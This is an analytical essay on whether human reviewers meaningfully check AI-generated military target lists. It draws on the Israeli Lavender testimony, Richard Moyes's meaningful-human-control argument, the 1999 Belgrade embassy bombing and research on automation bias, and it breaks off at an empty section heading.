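review time per target = number of reviewers × working minutes per reviewer ÷ number of targets

Five reviewers who each work ten hours have 3,000 minutes between them. They can spend 30 minutes on each target if there are 100, and 3 minutes if there are 1,000. If two reviewers have to examine every target, those times fall to 15 and 1.5 minutes per reviewer.

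Reviewers can also divide their time unevenly. With 1,000 targets, they could spend one minute on each of 900 simple cases, such as a rocket launcher in yesterday's photograph, and 21 minutes on each of the other 100. But they would need to know which cases are simple before examining them. On a list of people, the electrician might look like a simple case.

Even half an hour is of little use to a reviewer who can't read the electrician's language. A competent reviewer also knows the law and what a score means, since 71 out of 100 need not mean a 71 per cent chance that the electrician is a fighter. Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argues in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that both the analyst and the commander must understand how and why the software produced the target and the certainty attached to it. Cox, the former US military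 lawyer who replied to Elliott, wrote of very often finding legal concerns that people without highly specialised experience would not have recognised. An officer of the right rank can validly approve a strike without that experience.

The reviewer also needs something to compare the nomination with. Sylvia recommends corroborating it with other kinds of intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources. This helps only if the software did not already use the same material. If the electrician scored highly because of his phone records, an analyst who checks those records will find that they agree with the score.

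In the earlier example, the middle threshold gave a list of 1,800 fighters and 980 civilians. Suppose analysts check every name with informants, who confirm 80 per cent of the fighters and wrongly confirm 10 per cent of the civilians. If the informants' mistakes are unrelated to the software's, 1,440 fighters and 98 civilians stay on the list, and the share of fighters rises from 65 to 94 per cent. If the second source is only the same phone records in another format, it confirms all 2,780 names, and the share stays at 65 per cent. The file shows two sources in both cases. The independent check also removes 360 real fighters, so a commander who is short of targets may not welcome it.

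In July 2026, US House members from both parties introduced a bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). But a non-AI source is not necessarily independent. If an informant's report helped raise the electrician's score, checking the score against that report is circular.

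Finally, a reviewer with good grounds for doubt has to be able to act on them. Almost any officer who can approve a target is formally allowed to refuse one, but may not feel free to do so if a refusal brings a reprimand, or if the same name goes to another officer the next day. And if removing the electrician from the list requires proof that he is a civilian, he will probably stay on it, because nobody has collected any.

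### A test with wrong targets

An army can estimate how likely reviewers are to reject a wrong target by having planners slip nominations they know to be wrong into an exercise and count how many get through. Airport security services test their staff in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage. The planted targets would have to resemble the mistakes the software really makes. Most reviewers would reject a hospital labelled as a barracks, but they might still approve a wrongly listed electrician.

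During a war, a second team with more time could re-examine a random sample of approved targets. This would be less reliable than an exercise, because the second team may not know the right answer either.

Let N be the number of nominations, e the share that are wrong, and d the share of wrong nominations that reviewers catch. Reviewers then approve N × e × (1 − d) wrong targets. If 10 per cent of 1,000 nominations are wrong, reviewers approve 100 × (1 − d) wrong targets, along with all 900 correct ones, assuming they never reject a correct target.

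| Share of errors caught | Nominations rejected | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Half | 50 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 1.1% |

Even the best reviewers in the table reject only 9 per cent of what they see, so a low rejection rate does not prove that the review was bad or that the list was good. Two headquarters could each reject 10 nominations out of 1,000 even if the first list contained 10 errors and the reviewers found all of them, while the second contained 100 and the reviewers approved 90 of them.

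A high rejection rate can also be misleading. If a tenth of 1,000 nominations were wrong, reviewers who rejected every tenth name without reading the files would reject 100 nominations, but on average only 10 of those nominations would be wrong.

According to Elliott, Mimran says that Israeli reviewers sometimes reject the software's proposals. If so, at least some of them are able to refuse. Judging how well they review would also require knowing how many wrong targets reached them.

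### What Israeli officers said about their checks

Six Israeli intelligence officers gave the best-known testimony about people reviewing a computer-generated target list when they spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham about Lavender, the system that rates people in Gaza. All six had served in the war and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. Abraham does not name them and refers to several by a letter.

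The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reports that approving a person as a target was once slow. Before the war in Gaza, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the person was a senior member of Hamas, find out where he lived and establish when he was at home. People familiar with earlier wars told the newspaper that officers discussed each such decision and a legal adviser signed it off. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank, which expanded the list from a few dozen people to tens of thousands.

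The six said the army let officers adopt Lavender's results automatically about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff had manually checked the several hundred names behind the 90 per cent figure. From then on, if Lavender marked a man as a militant, officers were essentially to treat that as an order, without checking for themselves.

One of the six, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., said that officers at first checked that the machine had not made an error, but came to rely on it and then checked only that the target was a man. The military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. Officers could tell a target's sex by listening to a voice. "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," B. said, adding that he did dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".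 If the target was a man, bombing him was permitted, subject to an examination of the expected harm to civilians.

The 20 seconds were therefore spent checking whether this was the right person, and did not include estimating who else might die. That estimate could not correct a mistake about the target. Other officers said that nobody weighed the individual case beyond applying the preset limit on civilian deaths.

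Checking for a man's voice would not have saved the electrician, though it would have saved his sister if she had been carrying his old phone. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant gave his phone to his son, his older brother or another man. By this account, the check was real but caught hardly any of the errors that mattered, which puts it close to the top row of the table.

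B. said he spent only 20 seconds on each check because the system had proved itself. Lack of time does not fully explain such brief checks. Sixty of them take 20 minutes, and if B. did 60 in a ten-hour shift with no other duties, he could have spent ten minutes on each, though he may well have had other duties. Another officer said that verifying a senior commander was worth an intelligence officer's time but verifying a junior militant was not, and that in war one had to accept the software's margin of error. RUSI researcher Sylvia suggests that automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output), fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets probably all played a part.

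If B. is right, officers were under pressure to find more targets. "They really shouted at us," he said, and on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores. Under that pressure, an officer would have found it hard to take a name off the list for further study. Yet a third officer, C., described a list so long that losing one target hardly mattered. If an attack did not go ahead, officers moved on to the next target, with another 36,000 waiting. An army with that many nominations can reject a great many of them, as long as it does not judge its work by the number of strikes.

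The length of Lavender's list did not force the army to settle for 20 seconds per person. Thorough review would have taken a lot of staff time, but was perhaps feasible. At its longest, the list had 37,000 people on it. Reviewing each for 30 minutes would have taken 18,500 hours, which 100 reviewers working ten-hour shifts could have finished in under three weeks. The old procedure took much longer than half an hour per person, though, and people's circumstances would have changed during those weeks.

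### The 10 per cent error rate

The officers knew that about one result in ten was wrong. One of them explained that "mistakes were treated statistically", meaning that even if they did not know that the machine was right about a particular man, they knew that it was right often enough. B. defended this approach, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

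It is less clear what counted as an error in the sample. Abraham writes that Lavender reached 90 per cent accuracy in identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas", and elsewhere that the remaining 10 per cent were not members of its military wing. These standards differ because Hamas also governed Gaza, and a civil defence worker could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the team's examples of Hamas operatives included civil defence workers, and that it also used data on employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct results, and more than 10 per cent of the people on the list would have been civilians.

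The sample size is a smaller worry. If the staff checked 300 names at random and found 90 per cent correct, then probably between 87 and 93 per cent of the whole list was correct by the same definition.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own further restrictions. Shoshani, an Israeli spokesman, said commanders then decide separately whether to attack, and that every intelligence target needs the approval of an intelligence officer and a field commander (UPI, 2024). The military later said its data tools had reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate, according to a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald carried.

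Most of this describes what the rules require. Two approvals for every target are two formal authorisations, and B. could have given one of them in 20 seconds. Elliott points out that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second check. The military did say that analysts must examine each target independently. This is harder to reconcile with the officers' account than a gap between rules and practice would be, because the officers said that the army had told them the examination was unnecessary, not that they had broken a rule. Both versions could still be true if the written directives stayed in force while commanders told their staff something else. The order that approved the use of Lavender's results, if anyone wrote it down, would show whether that happened.

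In its reply, the IDF also denied using AI to pick out terrorist operatives or to predict who might be one. This is difficult to accept as it stands, because Unit 8200's head of AI described such a tool in a 2023 lecture. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said in a recording that Abraham obtained, though he also stressed that people make the final decisions. The military may mean that the tool only makes suggestions and an analyst makes the identification, but ranking people by their likeness to militants is prediction in the ordinary sense of the word.

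### How much the testimony can establish

B.'s description of his own work reflects badly on him, which is a reason to believe it. He also said he gave the interview partly because he had come to think that the killing of so many Palestinians endangered Israelis. Several officers, including some who defended the practice, independently described a minimal review. These accounts are good evidence that, in the early weeks of the war, officers in some Israeli operations rooms approved targets without examining why those people were on the list.

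The six officers' testimony is much weaker evidence of how the whole army worked. The 20-second figure comes from B. alone, who could speak only for his own checks and those he saw. The officers volunteered to speak, so they are not a random sample. Their dates are also hard to reconcile. E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, whereas others said that approval to automatically adopt Lavender's results came about two weeks in. None of them could say how many civilians died because a reviewer missed an error, since that would require knowing who each dead man was.

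Cox warned against treating reports from unnamed sources as fact, because readers can't tell whether such sources are unbiased or how much they know. This caution is fair, but serving officers who describe secret work to journalists can rarely give their names. The Guardian's article adds less confirmation than it might seem to, because Abraham shared the six officers' accounts with the newspaper before publication.

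David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, also urged people not to jump to conclusions, since the Israeli military had not given outsiders independent access to its system. He told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because machines were malfunctioning. The officers' account is largely consistent with this. They said people widened the definition of a militant, lowered the threshold and dropped the checks, while the software worked as its users expected.

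A year later the military had still not opened its systems to outsiders, according to Sylvia (2025). With access to the software, outsiders would learn how it scores people, but they would learn more about the review from its users' activity logs, if the army kept them. The logs could show which files an analyst opened, for how long, and what the analyst rejected. Although they wouldn't record the analyst's thinking, they could show that the analyst never opened the raw intelligence and so can't have examined it.

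### "Humans make decisions"

The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in spring 2026 that "we follow the law and humans make decisions", and that AI was not making lethal decisions. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that operators and their superiors, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully.

On 16 September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, told the congressional hearing on military AI that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control, Oliverio reports. The person pressing it may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendations.

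Mysyshyn's and Hegseth's statements are compatible, because Hegseth was talking about who authorises a strike and Mysyshyn about how meaningful that authorisation is. Hegseth's statement would be true whether an American officer worked exactly as B. did or spent an hour on every file.

The hearing did not establish which of these is closer to American practice. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, listed five witnesses in its official notice of the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. They came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, a think tank, a university and Mysyshyn's institute, and none came from the Pentagon. The commission also put Abraham's article on Lavender into its record, so the hearing drew on the Israeli testimony but did not confirm it.

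The pace of the American strikes on Iran does not show whether people reviewed each target or only authorised the strike. Michael Kurilla, a retired general who used to run US Central Command, said the command had built a system able to strike more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours a day, or 50 reviewers on ten-hour shifts, and a large headquarters could probably find that many. To show that its people review targets rather than just approve them, the Pentagon could publish how many reviewers it had on duty and how many wrong targets they caught in tests.

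## Richard Moyes's argument that commanders cannot question the list

Richard Moyes has argued that commanders may be unable to question the targets that software proposes. Even fifty reviewers are of little use if none of them can question those targets. Moyes is the managing partner of Article 36, a British not-for-profit that promotes public scrutiny of how states develop and use weapons. The organization is named after the article of Additional Protocol I that obliges states to review whether new weapons are legal.

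In December 2023 the Guardian quoted Moyes in an article on Gospel, the Israeli system that recommends buildings and other targets. Moyes said that a commander who relies on such a tool "is handed a list of targets a computer has generated". Commanders "don't necessarily know how the list has been created", Moyes said, and may not "have the ability to adequately interrogate and question the targeting recommendations". Moyes also warned that people who come to rely on these systems may become "cogs in a mechanised process" and stop meaningfully weighing the risk to civilians.

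Moyes hedges his remark twice. "Don't necessarily" allows that some commanders know where a list came from, and "adequately" allows that the others can ask something about it. The remark is easily mistaken for the much stronger claim that no commander can ever question what a computer proposes. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, comes close to that claim. It says that opacity prevents operators from understanding how an output arose "and therefore from interrogating it", though the next sentence softens this to users who cannot understand it or find it difficult. One well-informed officer would refute the stronger claim but not Moyes's, which is weaker because it leaves open how many commanders have this problem.

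### Where the argument comes from

Moyes had worked out the underlying idea seven years earlier, for autonomous weapons. He prepared Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) for a diplomatic meeting in Geneva. The paper explains "meaningful human control", a phrase the organisation had coined, which means human control substantial enough to carry legal and moral judgement over an attack. It starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in any real sense.

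The premise about the button also applies to target lists, because it concerns a human who is present but not in control. Moyes supported it with his reading of the law of armed conflict, which addresses people and requires them to judge each attack on a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time. He feared that autonomous weapons would lead armies to define "attack" so broadly that one legal judgement would cover many strikes over a wide area, including some that would be unlawful if judged individually. A commander who approves 200 targets with one signature raises a similar concern, even though each target is listed separately.

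The paper names four key elements of control:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that practical users can understand how it works
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time
- accountability to a certain standard, which extends beyond the commander to the people who produce the technology and the information

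Moyes and Heather Roff wrote a companion paper for the same meeting, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They defined transparency as a matter of design, meaning that someone should be able, if necessary, to "interrogate the system" about its goals and reasoning. Moyes used the verb "interrogate" again in his remark to the Guardian. But the 2016 papers did not require a commander to understand everything personally. Article 36 accepted that the information might come from a wider system of people and machines, provided that it came together at some point in an informed judgement.

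Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), also by Moyes, is more specific about what a commander has to understand. A target profile is the set of conditions under which a weapon applies force. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under anything heavier than about 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under anything heavier than about 150. Whoever lays an anti-personnel mine needs to know that a child weighs more than 10 kilograms, but not how the mine's spring works. Moyes argued that commanders must understand everything that falls within a profile, including the things they don't mean to attack.

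In that paper, Moyes set apart weapons that a commander aims at a chosen place and time, such as ordinary bombs and shells. Moyes acknowledged that faulty intelligence could send them to the wrong place, but they were not the main concern. Strikes from a computer-generated target list usually use these weapons, so the 2023 remark moved the concern from the weapon to the intelligence behind it.

### The argument in steps

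Moyes has not set the argument out formally, but the papers and the remark together suggest this version:

1. Approving a strike is meaningful human control only if someone makes an informed judgement about that attack.
2. An informed judgement requires the ability to question the grounds for treating the target as a target.
3. A commander who receives a computer-generated target list may not know how the software produced it.
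4. A commander who doesn't know this may be unable to question the entries adequately.
5. The commander's approval may therefore fall short of meaningful human control.

The claim that commanders may not know how the software produced the list is plausible for most systems. According to Opinio Juris' *Inhuman-in-the-loop* (2023), operators are unlikely to have a clear overview of the data available to the system, the data it learned from, its parameters, its success rates, how the benchmarks for those rates were set, or how frequent updates affect its accuracy. This is a general expectation about such systems, not a finding from watching officers at work.

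It is less clear that ignorance of the software prevents commanders from questioning the list. Moyes mentioned both problems to the Guardian without saying that one caused the other, whereas Human Rights Watch connected them with "therefore". Even if ignorance of the software does not prevent questioning, Moyes could still be right that commanders cannot question the list. A commander who knows the software well may be unable to question an entry because the file is empty or the aircraft is already in the air.

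### What a commander would need to know

Knowing "how the list has been created" can mean knowing how the system works, what evidence supports a particular entry, or how often the system errs. An officer can know any one of these without knowing the others.

Suppose software nominates a bakery at the edge of a town as a weapons workshop. It does so because a thermal camera shows that the ground floor is hot at three in the morning, lorries arrive before dawn, and the phone of a known fighter, who buys his bread there, is in the building most days at seven. The entry on the list consists of a location, a photograph and the label "weapons workshop".

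If an analyst shows the commander the three facts, the commander may well ask what else is hot at night and takes deliveries before dawn, a question that requires no knowledge of machine learning. An engineer could take an afternoon to explain to the commander how the software weighs images against phone records without either of them thinking of a bakery.

The error rate would not reveal the bakery either, but it helps to show how much a new piece of evidence should count. Suppose the software gives the building an 80 per cent chance of being a workshop, and past checks have found that four in five buildings with this score really were workshops. The odds are then 4 to 1. Drone video now shows a queue of people with shopping bags outside. Such a queue forms outside 3 per cent of workshops and 60 per cent of the other buildings that look like workshops to the software. The commander can combine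 the two:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a queue at a workshop ÷ chance of a queue at another building)

This gives 4 × (0.03 ÷ 0.60) = 0.2, or odds of 1 to 5. The chance that the building is a workshop has dropped from 80 per cent to about 17 per cent.

The calculation is valid only if the software did not use the drone video, since otherwise the commander would be counting the queue as evidence twice. So the commander does need to know something about the system, mainly what data it used. It would also help to know which kinds of building the software tends to list by mistake, just as it helps to know what sets off a mine. Anyone who had heard that the software confuses bakeries with workshops would have known what to ask.

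To question an entry, a commander therefore mostly needs the evidence for that entry. Questioning the whole list takes more knowledge of the system and its errors, because no single file would show that somebody had lowered the threshold for inclusion the week before. The weak step in the argument holds if "how the list has been created" includes the evidence behind each entry, but not if it means only how the software works.

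### Why the commander may be unable to find out

Opacity is the user's inability to find out how a recommendation was produced. Human Rights Watch distinguishes five types, which need different remedies, as the bakery example shows.

| Type of opacity | At the bakery | What could remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | The software gives no readable reason for the label "workshop" | A different design, in part; training and disclosure would do little |
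| Data-based | Nobody can tell which images and phone records the software used | Disclosure, if the army kept a record |
| Interaction of components | The camera, the classifier and the map each work alone, but together they mark the wrong building | Tests of the whole chain; disclosure by one supplier would not be enough |
| Institutional | The army classifies the phone data, or the supplier treats its method as a trade secret | Disclosure to the commander, who need not make anything public |
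| Procedural | Nobody wrote the documentation, trained the officer or allowed time for questions | Training, record-keeping, more staff and more time |

Only technical opacity comes from how the software works, and even there a designer can make the system display the images that mattered most. Secrecy, missing records and lack of training result from decisions that armies and their suppliers could change. Some of the secrecy has a purpose, since naming an informant in a file puts that person in danger. But if an army trusts an officer to order a strike, it can usually trust that officer with the reasons for it.

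Some systems are also more opaque than others, and Wood and colleagues warn that a criticism of one military AI system may not apply to another. They describe MetaConstellation, a Palantir product that combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors. According to the company, users can write their own rules for when it should alert them and can ask it in plain English to clarify its outputs. An officer who wrote the rule knows what triggered the alert. A language model's explanation is less reassuring, because it may sound sensible without matching how the software reached its result. The explanation is useful if it leads the officer to the original photograph.

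Human Rights Watch has a better argument than the one it introduces with "therefore". The data or the inference may be unreliable in ways the screen does not show, so the commander applies the law to a picture of the situation without being able to test it. The commander in the example could solve this problem by getting a view of the town from another source, without any explanation of the software.

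### Lists made by other people

One objection to Moyes's argument is that commanders relied on target lists made by other people long before computers helped to make them. The Israeli academic Tal Mimran told Brumfiel that Gospel imitates what a group of intelligence officers used to do, only much faster. Generals in earlier wars rarely knew how intelligence officers had reached their conclusions. If that was acceptable, the objection goes, a commander can accept a computer's list on the same terms.

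The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how badly those terms could work out. In March 1999, CIA officers began considering the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, as a target for NATO's air campaign. They had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but precision weapons need coordinates, as the American diplomat Thomas Pickering told the Chinese government in the official account, *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*. The officers instead arrived at the coordinates of the Chinese embassy, several hundred yards away. NATO bombed the embassy on 7 May, killing three Chinese journalists.

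CIA director George Tenet (1999) listed three basic failures in the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*. The technique for locating the arms agency was severely flawed, none of the military or intelligence databases that staff used to validate targets had the embassy in the right place, and the review process caught neither mistake. According to Pickering, nobody consulted anyone who might have recognised the building. China rejected the American explanation that the bombing was an accident.

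Anyone who approved this target had good reasons to trust it. A specialist agency had proposed it, and the target was lawful. The databases showed no problem because they all had the same gap. Reports about the 2026 Minab school strike also describe outdated information about a building, so this kind of error is not confined to the paper maps of the 1990s.

The Belgrade strike was also an exception. Its target was the only one the CIA selected in the 78-day campaign, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported, and the Pentagon and NATO planned almost all the strikes. In *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, said he knew of no other case in the campaign in which planners had located a legitimate target in the wrong building. Hand-made lists could evidently put targets in the right buildings, at least when experienced staff made them.

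Sixteen years later, on the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a site in Hawija, in northern Iraq, where Islamic State was making car bombs. The explosives inside blew up, wrecking the surrounding neighbourhood and killing at least 70 people, many of them civilians. A Dutch officer in the American-led coalition could refuse a target for Dutch aircraft. In January 2025, a Dutch commission of inquiry under the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager reported that the Netherlands had depended heavily on American intelligence and had too little information to assess the risks independently.

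The Dutch needed to know how much explosive was in the building and who lived near it, not how an algorithm worked. They depended largely on their partner for that information, and without it their right to refuse was of limited use. The commission criticised this dependence and did not treat it as an ordinary feature of coalition warfare that excused the result.

These two cases show that software did not create the problem Moyes describes. They also suggest that old habits of trust are not good enough for computer-generated lists. The CIA's flawed method for locating buildings produced only one wrong target because the agency nominated only one. The same flaw in software that nominates hundreds of targets could misplace many of them before anyone noticed. American officials also knew within hours that they had hit the wrong building, Hamre said, and within weeks they could explain how a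 street address had led them to an embassy. A mistake may be much harder to explain when the target came from a pattern that software learned from data.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) defends trust on more general grounds. The paper is mainly about robots under military command, and it considers meaningful human control too limiting because it assumes that humans will micromanage machines with little autonomy. Many Western armies practise mission command, in which a commander sets the aim and the acceptable risk, then trusts subordinates to work out the rest, so a general who insisted on understanding every nomination would be commanding poorly.

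But on the same account, mission command depends on subordinates who are competent at the task, share the commander's understanding of the problem and use their initiative. Hepworth and colleagues ask whether machines can satisfy such principles, and answer "Yes and No" for several of the principles. A good intelligence officer who is uneasy about a target will say so without being asked, whereas software reports only the kinds of doubt its designers built it to report.

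### Checking the target instead of the software

A commander may be able to check a target without understanding the software that proposed it, just as a driver who doesn't know how satellite navigation works can still see that the road ahead ends in a river. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is good evidence for this. A diplomat who had been to a reception at the embassy could have corrected the CIA without knowing how it had found the coordinates.

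This is the most damaging of the objections, because it means that commanders can question the software's results without understanding how it works. The objection is weaker when they have little to check those results against. They can check for the queue outside the bakery, but nothing comparable distinguishes the electrician from a fighter.

Some building targets depend on claims about people. Gospel reportedly recommends the family homes of suspected militants. A reviewer can confirm that the building exists and that a family lives there, but a photograph cannot show whether one of them is a fighter, which is the reason for the strike. Moyes was talking about Gospel, but his remark applies more strongly to Lavender, the system that rates people, which journalists revealed four months later.

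Checking the target also requires some knowledge of where the information came from. The staff who validated the Belgrade target checked it against several databases. They would have needed to know that none of these had the embassy's current address, and they couldn't have learned that by examining the target more closely. So the objection reduces what a commander has to know about the system, but the commander still needs some knowledge of its sources.

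### Accuracy instead of explanation

A commander might accept a list because tests show that it is usually right, just as doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, even when nobody fully understands why. Moyes can't dismiss this idea entirely, since Roff and Moyes named a source's past reliability as one of the things that give people confidence in information. Sylvia of RUSI also sees some promise in it, and thinks that software that attaches a percentage to each identification, instead of a plain yes or no, could make targeting more transparent and more accurate if analysts and commanders understand what the percentage is based on.

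An overall accuracy figure can hide large differences between kinds of target. Suppose the software has correctly identified 900 of the 1,000 buildings on a list, which makes the list 90 per cent accurate. Most of the buildings are isolated sites in open country, where the software does well, and the rest are busy buildings in towns, where it does much worse.

| Kind of building | Entries | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
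| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated sites | 900 | 873 | 27 | 97% |
| Busy buildings in towns | 100 | 27 | 73 | 27% |
| Whole list | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The bakery is a busy building in a town, and almost three-quarters of the list's entries for such buildings are wrong. A commander who knows only the overall figure would think there was a 90% chance that it was a workshop. Most of the civilians are also in the town buildings. These numbers are invented, but any system that identifies some kinds of target more accurately than others will have the same problem to some degree.

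Testers could deal with this by measuring accuracy separately for each kind of target and each area. They would have to repeat the tests after every update because, as Opinio Juris points out, updates can change a system's accuracy. They would also need a strict definition of a correct result, which the Israeli military may have lacked when it checked its sample of Lavender's names. An accuracy figure that met these conditions would be worth more than many human explanations, because an analyst can explain a decision fluently and still be wrong.

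Measured accuracy would still not fully replace an explanation. A commander who knows that 3 per cent of isolated sites are wrong needs evidence about the individual buildings to identify the 27 wrong ones. A doctor can also stop a drug if the patient reacts badly, but a commander learns of a mistaken strike only after it has killed people. Measured accuracy is most useful for deciding which entries need a closer look and whether to use the software at all.

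### Other people in the chain

Moyes's argument seems to largely leave out the analysts, lawyers and planners who have usually handled a target before the commander does. One of them may well know something the commander does not. Elliott reports that Mimran and Gal Dahan defend Israel's procedure on these grounds.

The 2016 papers allow for this, because they let several people each hold part of the understanding as long as those parts are combined in a judgement. A chain of human decisions therefore meets Moyes's objection if at least one person has examined the evidence and either has the authority to stop the strike or can get someone with that authority to hear their concerns. Reports differ on whether Israel's system met this condition. According to media accounts summarised in RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, the analyst's only role was to confirm the target before passing it to the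 commander.

The number of people involved is, by itself, weak evidence of how well targets are checked. If four reviewers each catch half of all wrong targets and their mistakes are unrelated, only about 6 per cent of the wrong targets will get past all four. If the four read the same summary and are misled by the same things, half will get past them, the same share as with one reviewer.

The Belgrade bombing also involved a long chain of people. Tenet told Congress that the mistake was not the work of one organisation or one individual, according to USINFO's *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that a mid-level CIA officer repeatedly questioned the targeting of the building, but neither the CIA nor the US military's European Command heeded the warnings, and NATO bombed it. Tenet later praised the officer for going "well beyond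 the call of duty", although questioning the target should have been part of the officer's duty.

An inquiry could trace a single entry on a computer-generated list to find out who saw the evidence, who knew the error rate and whether either of them could have stopped the strike. A diagram showing six human approvals would not answer these questions. A commander's limited knowledge of the software would not prove Moyes right either, because the commander may have an excellent analyst.

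### The call for a halt

In March 2026, four weeks after the American campaign against Iran began, Article 36 went well beyond the 2023 remark. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) calls on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. The proposed rules would prevent such systems from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. States would have to make the systems traceable and disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results.

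The halt would bar any use of software as a basis for recommending targets, while the later rules might let it contribute as long as people relied mainly on something else. In the bakery example, an army could eventually use the software to notice the hot building, if an analyst then used other evidence to make the case for attacking it.

Other groups have made similar demands. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system. In a joint statement, rights groups argue that human review may become a formality if software generates targets too fast for anyone to examine them, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*. The groups also ask technology companies to stop selling such systems for targeting people.

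The argument that commanders may be unable to question a list does not by itself justify halting use of the software, because an army could respond by giving them the evidence, training them and slowing down. To justify a halt, one also has to believe that armies will not do these things in time, and that civilians would be safer without the software. On the second point, Guyot and Moyes say that the pattern so far has been more attacks "with scant human evaluation", and that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm in actual wars.

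The best public evidence that targets receive little evaluation is still the Israeli officers' limited testimony about Lavender. The claim about the volume of targets is better supported, at least for Israel. A halt would probably slow the supply of targets. It would be less certain to protect civilians, because an army short of listed targets might attack fewer places or might choose them less carefully.

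Guyot and Moyes give another reason for a halt, which doesn't depend on what commanders can question. They argue that people have a right to keep their personal data out of these systems, which treat whole populations as objects to process and label for violence. An army could show its commanders every message behind the electrician's score and still violate this right. It is hard to see how the electrician could exercise it against an enemy army that was intercepting his calls. The right would be easier to enforce against the companies that hold the data, and Guyot and Moyes want states to require private companies to protect it.

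## Experiments on how people respond to machine recommendations

An officer who is able to question a target may still not do so. Moyes's warning that people could become cogs in a mechanised process was a prediction about behaviour that experiments can test. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even against other evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. People can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even with evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement.

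### How automation bias arises

Part of the explanation is attention. According to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, military software ideally takes over technical and tactical detail so that people can spend more time on larger matters such as complying with the law. But whether the electrician is a fighter can easily be mistaken for a detail. People also watch a machine less closely when it has performed well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The Israeli officer B. gave a similar reason for his 20-second checks.

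Disagreeing also takes more work. An analyst can accept the electrician's nomination with a click, but to reject it he may have to read months of messages and write down his reasons. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* argues that people also accept wrong outputs because they regard AI as trustworthy. In one of its experiments, people who had sorted images with a biased AI kept making the same mistakes after the researchers took the AI away. An analyst who has worked from a list for months might therefore pick out the same kinds of people by hand, so his agreement with the software would be weak evidence that it is right.

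Agreeing with the software can be easier to defend than overruling it. An officer who approves a bad nomination can point to the software, while one who removes a real fighter from the list can cite only their own judgement. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a fear that soldiers will take less care the more they can blame the technology that assists them. However, *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* reports that uncertainty about who is accountable can make people more reluctant to delegate to AI. How officers respond probably depends on which mistakes their army punishes.

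Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when an officer approves a strike on the electrician. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. If the software's map doesn't show the clinic next door, nobody may look for one. Most of the experiments below test for errors of commission, which are easier to study because the researcher only has to supply a wrong answer. Omission may matter as much in targeting, since a reviewer can spend an hour on a file without noticing what is missing from it.

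### Civilians who changed their minds

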